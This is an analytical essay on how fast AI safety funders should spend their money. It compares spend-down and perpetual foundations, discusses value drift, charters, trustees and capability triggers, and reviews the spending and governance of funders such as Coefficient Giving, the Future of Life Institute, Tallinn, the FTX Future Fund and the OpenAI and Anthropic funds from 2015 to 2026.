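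In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and close on 31 December 2045, rather than 20 years after his death as previously planned. The foundation then had about $77 billion, and Gates promised it nearly all of his remaining fortune of about $107 billion. Its planned budget of $9 billion a year is about 5% of the combined total, so a foundation that plans to close can still start out spending at the rate of a perpetual one.

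Gates chose the closing date with health and poverty in mind. Based on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert figures, there is roughly a 30% chance that AGI arrives before the foundation closes. The new date also shows how easily a living founder can change a plan. Gates chose to spend sooner, but another founder could choose to delay.

### How often long-lived funds go wrong

The failure rate of charitable funds is hard to measure because lists of old foundations leave out most of those that disappeared. Dickens roughly estimated that 0.5% of institutions stop pursuing their founder's aims each year. At that rate, a fund has a 98.5% chance of keeping its aims for three years, 86% for 30 years and 37% for 200 years. For a funder who plans to wait no more than 30 years, this value drift would then be a fairly minor drawback.

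A foundation can change greatly without anyone breaking the law. Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in 1976, complaining that its staff had little sympathy for capitalism, the source of its money. By then the foundation was 40 years old and very rich, but his family no longer controlled it.

A steady yearly rate also doesn't account for the risk that many funds fail at once. English donors spent centuries endowing chantries, which paid priests to pray for the dead. Someone who had studied chantries in 1500 would have thought them very safe, but in 1547 the Crown abolished more than 2,000 of them and took their property.

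Transformative AI could be a similar shock. If the yearly risk of losing control of a fund rose to 10% for five years, the fund would have a 59% chance of surviving that period, compared with 98% at Dickens's rate. A patient funder could keep its money through decades of ordinary risk and then lose it in the years it had been saving for.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It has since dropped explicit references to safety from its mission and dissolved four safety teams over about two years, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of its first year after restructuring. The foundation's mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity (Taylor 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). People can therefore disagree about whether OpenAI has abandoned its purpose, but a donor who cared mainly about safety has good reason to think 0.5% a year is too optimistic for institutions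 this close to AI.

### Ways to bind a fund

The simplest protection is a charter that states the fund's purpose and perhaps a closing date. But nobody can foresee every situation the charter will have to cover. Alfred Nobel's will told his executors to invest in "safe securities", which they took to mean mostly bonds and loans. Inflation and taxes then reduced the fund's real value. The Nobel Foundation gained wide freedom to buy shares in the 1950s, but the prizes did not regain their original value until 1991. A charter written for AI safety in 2026 could go out of date much faster. For example, if it allowed spending only on human researchers, the fund could not buy AI labour.

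Independent trustees can interpret an organization's purpose as circumstances change. Anthropic has given trustees influence over the company itself. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that the trust now elects four of the seven directors. One difficulty with this design is that the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so a few appointments could change the trust's character. One of the five seats was also empty when Anthropic went public.

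Others can also override the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, although the required majority grows over time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Even trustees who cannot be overruled may struggle in an intelligence explosion, because a board that meets every few months would have to judge events that change every week.

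A donor who worries about their own future choices can give up control irrevocably. Forethought suggests handing the money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. Feeney did something similar when he transferred his wealth to Atlantic decades before it closed. Giving up control prevents a donor from changing their mind during an AI boom, but it also prevents them from stepping in if the new trustees turn out to be timid or the constitution describes the wrong problem. A safer approach is to hand over part of the money now and the rest after seeing how the first part goes.

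A donor can also write a rule that releases money when AI reaches a stated capability. For example, a fund might have to spend half its reserve within a year once an independent evaluator finds that AI can complete month-long software projects 80% of the time. This helps prevent trustees from putting off spending indefinitely. But AI could transform the world without passing that test, or a company could keep its best model secret. The money could also arrive late. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, and the fund takes six months to confirm the result and start paying, AI will by then handle tasks almost three times as long.

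The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund already has a trigger, though it is for adding money rather than releasing it. According to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's final prospectus, Anthropic's board can make the first of its optional 2% additions once the share price passes $124.50, and the second once it passes about $187. The price must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average over the last ten days must also exceed the threshold.

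These conditions stop a brief jump in the price from activating the trigger, but 90 trading days is more than four months, which could be far too slow in an intelligence explosion. The board can also decline to add the shares. A trigger meant to bind trustees would need to leave them less choice. It should take effect when any one of several tests is met, or on a fixed date if none has been.

### If transformative AI is 3 or 30 years away

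Suppose a funder thinks transformative AI will arrive in either three years or 30, and that any money left by then will be useless. The table compares five plans at a 5% return and an η of 0.5. A plan scores 100% if it does as much good as the best plan for a funder who knew the date.

| Plan | AI arrives in 3 years | AI arrives in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Spend down over 3 years | 100% | 22% |
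| Spend down over 30 years | 42% | 92% |
| Perpetual, paying out 5% a year | 38% | 81% |
| Patient: save for 20 years, then spend down over 10 | 0% | 70% |
| Mixed: 30% over 3 years, 70% over 30 years | 65% | 83% |

The perpetual foundation does worse than the 30-year spend-down in both cases because it still has more than 90% of its money after 30 years. A funder that expects its money to become useless at some point should not plan to last forever. The patient fund does well only if AI arrives late and its managers start spending at the right time.

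Choosing between the mixed plan and the 30-year spend-down is harder. The mixed plan does 55% more good than the spend-down if AI arrives early and 9% less if it arrives late. If the two dates are equally likely and a year of grants is equally valuable in both cases, the spend-down does about 3% more good on average, because a late arrival leaves many more years in which to do good. The mixed plan is better if the funder cares equally about doing well in each case. Giving the two cases equal weight makes sense for AI safety, where the aim is for transformative AI to go well whenever it comes and the number of years of grants matters only as a means to that.

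With $10 billion, the mixed plan grants nearly $1.5 billion in each of the first three years. If AI has not arrived by then, the annual budget falls to about $430 million, and organisations that grew on the early money would have to lay off staff. The funder can limit the layoffs by spending the faster pot mostly on work with a natural end, such as a set of experiments, and the slower one on salaries. It can also move money between the pots each year as forecasts change.

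A funder that trusts itself to make those adjustments does not need two legal bodies. The case for having two depends on value drift and staff habits. Staff who must empty a fund by 2029 will look for different projects from staff who must make one last until 2056, and neither group can quietly take the other's money. A sensible version would include a rule that moves some money from the slower fund to the faster one if AI capabilities advance sooner than expected.

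### The OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

The OpenAI Foundation resembles a perpetual foundation in structure, but its spending is closer to that of a patient fund. It has no closing date, and it has a continuing job because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the nonprofit in control of the company. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the foundation presented that $1 billion as an early part of its $25 billion commitment. The sum is about 0.6% of the $167 billion the foundation held at the end of 2025.

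If η is 1, a rate that low suits a funder who expects the money to stay useful for about 170 years, so it is a strange choice for an organisation whose mission is about AGI. *$1 billion is not enough* makes a similar complaint, arguing that everyone should agree the amount is far too small. The 5% rule does not apply because the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, according to the New York Times report quoted by Slashdot. If it were, it would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year.

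The foundation has practical reasons to start slowly. It has only recently begun to hire staff, and most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which are hard to sell in large amounts before the company goes public. But Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a special class of share lets the foundation control OpenAI's board even if it sells its whole 26% stake. It could therefore spend down its money and remain a permanent overseer of the company.

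The directors who would make that decision are not very independent of the company. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Selling shares quickly could lower OpenAI's value, and the nine shared directors have duties to the company's investors.

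The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is closer to a patient fund, since it is designed to let its stake grow with the company. Anthropic made it a wholly owned limited liability company rather than a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between different forms of giving. The fund therefore also has no minimum payout. It may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, which rules out some of the work that could matter most if AI arrives soon.

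For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund gives away, 日本時事新聞 reports. Once the board approves separate rules, control will pass to four managers: the co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As co-founders, three of the four have large personal holdings in the company whose shares the fund would have to sell. The fund's shares carry no votes while it holds them, but they generally become voting shares when it sells them to outsiders. Sales would therefore dilute the votes of other ordinary shareholders, though the founders' special share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote.

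Anthropic says it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. The rules could still include a minimum payout or a capability trigger. At the listing price, a 5% minimum payout would release about $3.5 billion a year.

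## What AI safety funders have spent, 2015 to 2026

The Anthropic and OpenAI funds have barely started to give, but other AI safety funders have made grants since 2015. Their yearly totals are hard to compare because some funders report commitments and others report payments. A funder that promises $30 million over three years may report all $30 million in the first year but pay only $10 million that year. Some totals are sums of recommended grants, which a donor may still decide not to fund.

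### From 2015 to 2021

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says that Elon Musk provided the seed money for the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety, soon after the institute was founded in 2014. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the 2015 programme gave $7 million to 37 projects. Recipients must have received the money gradually, because tax filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page show that the institute spent only $1.7 million on all its activities in 2015, and $9.4 million from 2015 through 2018. By 2020 its yearly spending had fallen below $500,000.

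Open Philanthropy, which explained its interest in advanced AI in Karnofsky's 2016 essay, became the largest funder of AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts Open Philanthropy's total AI safety grants at $336 million, about 60% of the field's outside funding. The organization had granted more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014, so about a twelfth of its money went to AI safety. The true share was probably larger, because *Longtermist Funders* counts only about $50 million for 2024, less than a third of what Open Philanthropy reports for that year.

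Tallinn has given much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million. Independent assessors rate applications and recommend grants, which donors then fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not hold a large endowment. In 2020 Tallinn also made a five-year pledge linked to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency.

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute $665.8 million, according to Longterm Wiki. Cook and Corlouer thought all funders combined had spent less than that on AI safety by 2022. The institute spent $16 million in 2021, lost $124 million on sales of assets, and ended the year with $537 million.

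The field as a whole was still spending little. Techdirt's *2023*, an article critical of the AI safety movement, estimated that effective altruists had put half a billion dollars into the field since 2014, which is roughly $50 million a year.

### The FTX Future Fund

When the FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). It began with an open call that gave people three weeks to apply. More than 1,700 did, and the fund accepted 69 of them for a total of $27 million.

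It also gave more than 100 people, known as regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. They could recommend grants to projects they knew about, and the fund's staff usually reviewed each recommendation within 72 hours. By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants worth $31 million, and staff had made another 25 worth $73 million without using either method.

Only $20 million of the fund's roughly $132 million total went to AI. Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million, and building up effective altruism $34 million. The fund therefore added less directly to AI safety budgets than its overall size suggests, though some people it supported through other programmes may have gone on to work on AI.

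The FTX Future Fund had committed $160 million by 1 September 2022, according to Fortune. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) gets its higher total by adding more than $50 million from regrantors. The fund's June total already included regrantors' grants, so ChainCatcher may have counted them twice.

FTX collapsed in November. The fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund might not be able to honour many of the grants it had promised, according to a report on Binance. There seems to be no public total of how much the fund had paid.

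The collapse is weak evidence against spending fast. By September the fund had committed only about 1% of Bankman-Fried's estimated $17 billion fortune. If the fund had saved that money, it would have lost it in the collapse, and fewer projects would have received anything. But the creditors of a bankrupt company can sometimes reclaim its grants, even after they have been paid out.

Recipients were most exposed when they had planned around money they had not yet received. For example, another Bankman-Fried family charity had promised the news organisation ProPublica instalments in April 2023 and April 2024, and put both on hold. Paying sooner would have protected recipients at little cost. A funder that earns 5% a year on its investments gives up about $140,000 in returns by paying a $3 million grant all at once instead of in three yearly instalments.

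It is harder to say whether the fund's grants were worse because it made them quickly. Its staff said the open call went somewhat worse than they had expected. They thought they could produce more than twice as much value per hour in other ways, but still considered the return on money and staff time reasonable. However, they were judging grants they had chosen themselves, after only a few months. A better test would be to follow funded and rejected applicants for several years, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

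### Yearly totals

The table lists the available yearly figures for four funders. The columns should not be added because they measure different things and some grants pass through more than one organisation. A dash marks years without a comparable figure.

| Year | Future of Life Institute, all spending | Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving, committed | Tallinn | FTX Future Fund, committed to all causes |
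|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.7 million | – | – | – |
| 2016 | $2.7 million | – | – | – |
| 2017 | $2.0 million | – | – | – |
| 2018 | $3.0 million | – | – | – |
| 2019 | $1.3 million | – | – | – |
| 2020 | $0.5 million | – | – | – |
| 2021 | $16 million | – | – | – |
| 2022 | $379 million, including large transfers | – | – | $160–210 million |
| 2023 | $16 million | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $17 million | $168 million | $51 million given | – |
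| 2025 | $46 million | $351 million | $34 million recommended | – |
| 2026 | – | Over $1 billion expected | $25–34 million recommended | – |

Fortune (2025) reports an estimate by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried had together given more than $1 billion to work on existential risk from AI. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about as much in 2026 alone.

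Other funders are growing quickly too. Longview Philanthropy directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and, based on the first half of 2026, is on pace for about $350 million this year. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to increase its giving from about $30 million to $100 million. The main funders' expected budgets add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. The 2026 total is well above the $1 billion a year that Stein-Perlman thinks safety nonprofits use, partly because recipients will spend many of the new grants over several years.

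### How Coefficient Giving sped up

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Its stated reasons are shorter timelines and new money that may soon enter the field, which it wants organisations to be ready to use. As evidence of shorter timelines, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking cites fast progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of leading AI companies, and personal experience of using AI daily.

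Coefficient Giving has also sped up its grant approvals. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Larger grants let each member of staff commit more money. Coefficient Giving made most of its grants of over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks in 2026. It names three especially large AI commitments:

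| Recipient | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving | $160 million | Not stated | – |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | 2 years | More than $35 million |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68 million | 3 years | $23 million |

Together these come to about $300 million, nearly 30% of the expected total for 2026. The $70 million for Redwood is about twice the $36 million that Stan reported in September. Stan may have been describing an earlier or smaller award, since Coefficient Giving calls the $70 million a recent recommendation.

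It encourages grantees to ask for larger budgets for computing and salaries. It is also using a programme called Project Tailwind to look for people, especially staff at leading AI companies, to start new organisations. But it still turns down many good proposals, and staff time remains its main limit.

Its payments are probably rising more slowly than its commitments. If it paid every grant in three equal yearly parts, starting in the year of the commitment, it would pay about $506 million in 2026, around half of what it commits that year. It would still pay $450 million in 2027 even if it made no new commitments that year. A funder that speeds up in this way also commits itself to cash payments over the next two or three years, which could be difficult to meet if its wealth is in volatile shares.

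### The Future of Life Institute's endowment

The Future of Life Institute has faced criticism for giving slowly. It reportedly holds several hundred million dollars and paid out about $30 million in 2025. The institute's *Financial Statements* roughly confirm the payout figure, listing $26.7 million in grants to charities and $2 million in contracts and awards. The institute spent $46.2 million in total, including on its own staff and campaigns.

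The size of the endowment is harder to check, because the Future of Life Institute itself had only $5.7 million of assets at the end of 2025. In 2022 it recorded $372.7 million in grants and lost $150.8 million on its investments, and its net assets fell from $537 million to less than $12 million. Someone who looked only at these accounts would conclude that it had spent about 70% of its money that year.

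Much of that money had moved to a related organisation. According to Kindora, which compiles charity filings, the institute gave $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation, led by the institute's president, Max Tegmark. In 2022 the foundation had assets of $147.7 million and made one grant, of $10 million, according to Grantable. A later filing on Kindora seems to show assets of $174.4 million.

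These sources account for about $180 million. Another $210 million of the institute's 2022 grants went elsewhere, and other related organisations may still hold some of it. The reported total of several hundred million dollars is plausible, but these filings do not confirm it.

In 2025 the institute received $45.2 million from Lightcone, almost all of its income. Adding that transfer to the institute's own grants would count much of the same money twice. Lightcone's recent grants also include $20.75 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds, so some of that money may not have reached a working charity yet.

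The Future of Life Institute says part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment to give it long-term stability and independence. It accepts no money from governments, large technology companies or AI companies, so it would have fewer sources of new funding if it spent everything quickly. This is a sensible reason for an advocacy group to keep a reserve, but it would be a weaker reason to spend slowly if transformative AI is only a few years away.

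The Future of Life Institute has also sped up its spending. Its *Audited Financial Statements* show grants of $9.2 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024, and its 2025 grants were almost four times the 2024 total. Its total 2025 spending was about 26% of its capital if it had about $180 million, or 9% if it had $500 million. Both rates are above the 7.4% that the simple formula gives for a ten-year median timeline and an η of 1, and the higher rate is also above the 17.8% for a four-year median.

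### Tallinn's grants

*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million in grants that reached their final recipients in 2024, plus $2 million for administration and software. Tallinn's pledge set a minimum of $42 million, the value of 20,000 ether at the year's lowest price of $2,100. At half that price, the minimum would have been $21 million, regardless of any change in AI timelines.

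The five-year pledge ended in 2024. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million of grants, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and about 86% of that was for AI. The $34 million is not directly comparable with the 2024 total, because it leaves out grants Tallinn made in other ways.

For its main round in 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million but recommended $63.6 million, after Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor. The individual recommendations add up to about $29 million from Moskovitz and $25 million from Tallinn. Another $9 million seems to consist of matching pledges by Tallinn, which depend on recipients raising money from other people. Tallinn's part is therefore at most $34 million, about the same as in 2025.

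### Spending rates in about 2022 and 2026

Calculating a funder's spending rate requires knowing its capital as well as its grants, and most of these funders do not publish their capital. The money behind Coefficient Giving might total $10 billion to $30 billion, but that range is only a guess. MacAskill's older figure for Good Ventures' potential assets was $11 billion, and the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave to a nonprofit is now worth billions. Longterm Wiki's guess for Tallinn's fortune is $3 billion to $10 billion or more.

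| Funder and period | Amount | Estimated capital | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety donors, 2022, using Cook and Corlouer's figures | Up to $120 million | $4 billion | Up to 3% |
| The same spending without FTX's expected money | Up to $120 million | $2 billion | Up to 6% |
| FTX Future Fund, February to September 2022 | $160–210 million committed, all causes | $17 billion | 0.9–1.2% in about six months |
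| Future of Life Institute, 2021 | $16 million spent | $537 million | 3% |
| Future of Life Institute and Lightcone, 2025 | $46 million spent | $180–500 million | 9–26% |
| Tallinn, 2024 | $51 million given | $3–10 billion | 0.5–1.7% |
| Tallinn, 2026, main round only | $25–34 million recommended | $3–10 billion | 0.25–1.1% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million committed | $10–30 billion | 0.6–1.7% |
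| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | $1 billion committed | $10–30 billion | 3.3–10% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026, if it pays over three years | $506 million paid | $10–30 billion | 1.7–5% |

The 3% spending rate for 2022 was below every main result of Cook and Corlouer's model. When FTX's money disappeared, the same spending became about twice as large a share of what was left, so the rate can rise a lot without any funder making an extra grant.

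Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments could match the 4 to 6% from Cook's follow-up, which used uncertain inputs, but they remain below the 25 to 35% from the original model for a 2030 median. Its payments may still be below 4%.

But this comparison probably makes Coefficient Giving's spending look slower than it is. The models cover only money meant for AI safety, while Coefficient Giving's donors also support global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. If a third of the money is for AI safety, the 2026 commitments are 10 to 30% of that third, which fits timelines as short as four years. Outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient Giving is spending too slowly without knowing how its donors divide their fortune between causes.

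Tallinn's spending rate looks low under almost any model that assumes short timelines, but he too may want to keep some of his wealth for other purposes. Much of it may be in private shares that he cannot easily sell.

Rising share prices can lower a funder's spending rate even while its grants grow. If a fund's shares triple in value and it only doubles its grants, a rate of 5% falls to 3.3%. Tallinn's grants in 2024 came to $51 million. That is more than 5% of his fortune as publicly estimated in 2019, at $900 million to $1 billion, but at most 1.7% of the current guess.

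The simple formula gives the same best spending rate regardless of the fund's size. A funder whose wealth triples should therefore triple its grants, unless it cannot sell its shares or has changed its view of future returns, timelines or other donors. A funder that increases its grants may still be spending too slowly if its wealth has grown faster.

### What determined the pace

Coefficient Giving lists shorter AI timelines first among its reasons for spending faster, but they can explain only part of the increase. If η is 1, shortening the median timeline from 24 years to four raises the best spending rate about fivefold. Coefficient Giving's commitments rose sixfold in two years, and few forecasters shortened their timelines that much over the same period.

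The timing of Open Philanthropy's commitments does not perfectly match changes in AI forecasts. Its commitments doubled in 2025, when several well-known forecasters were moving their predictions later, and almost tripled in 2026, when forecasters were moving them earlier. Its staff may have disagreed with those forecasters in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* said that year that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade.

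Coefficient Giving's grants to other causes also suggest that AI timelines are not the only reason its AI grants have grown. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, almost as fast as its AI grants. Timelines may explain some of that increase too, because advances in AI could make biological attacks easier. But Coefficient Giving is also significantly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, where timelines matter less. The expectation of new donors applies to all these causes and probably explains more of the general increase than timelines do.

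Wealth had a clearer effect on some other funders. Tallinn's pledge rose and fell with the price of ether. The Future of Life Institute's yearly spending rose more than thirtyfold just after Buterin's gift, and the FTX Future Fund existed only because Bankman-Fried seemed to be very rich. These donors may also have considered timelines, but they could not have given so much without sudden gains in wealth.

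Staff shortages held back giving even when money was available. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had limited those grants too much over the previous year or two (Favaloro). Open Philanthropy struggled to hire people with the right technical knowledge. In autumn 2023 it was recruiting for more than 20 roles across its work on catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving now has about 70 staff working on AI safety, so giving $1 billion a year would mean about $14 million per person.

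Hiring will probably remain a limit. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, expects the few dozen grantmakers in the field worldwide to soon direct more than $1 billion a year, and possibly several billion. Shorter approval processes help, but they leave fewer chances to notice a weak plan before the grant goes out.

The evidence is mixed on how many good projects are available to fund. Favaloro said that when Open Philanthropy looked for technical safety grants it might be missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start. But Tallinn described Survival and Flourishing Fund money as "ridiculously contested". Both could be right if many small groups need money but few can use tens of millions of dollars well. In that case, Coefficient Giving's efforts to create new organisations make sense, because approving existing applications faster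 would not produce enough large projects.

A shortage of good projects can also keep a funder from spending faster when timelines shorten. In 2025 Tallinn said he had no plan for giving away his money before AI arrived, partly because his timelines were uncertain. He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what he should spend it on.
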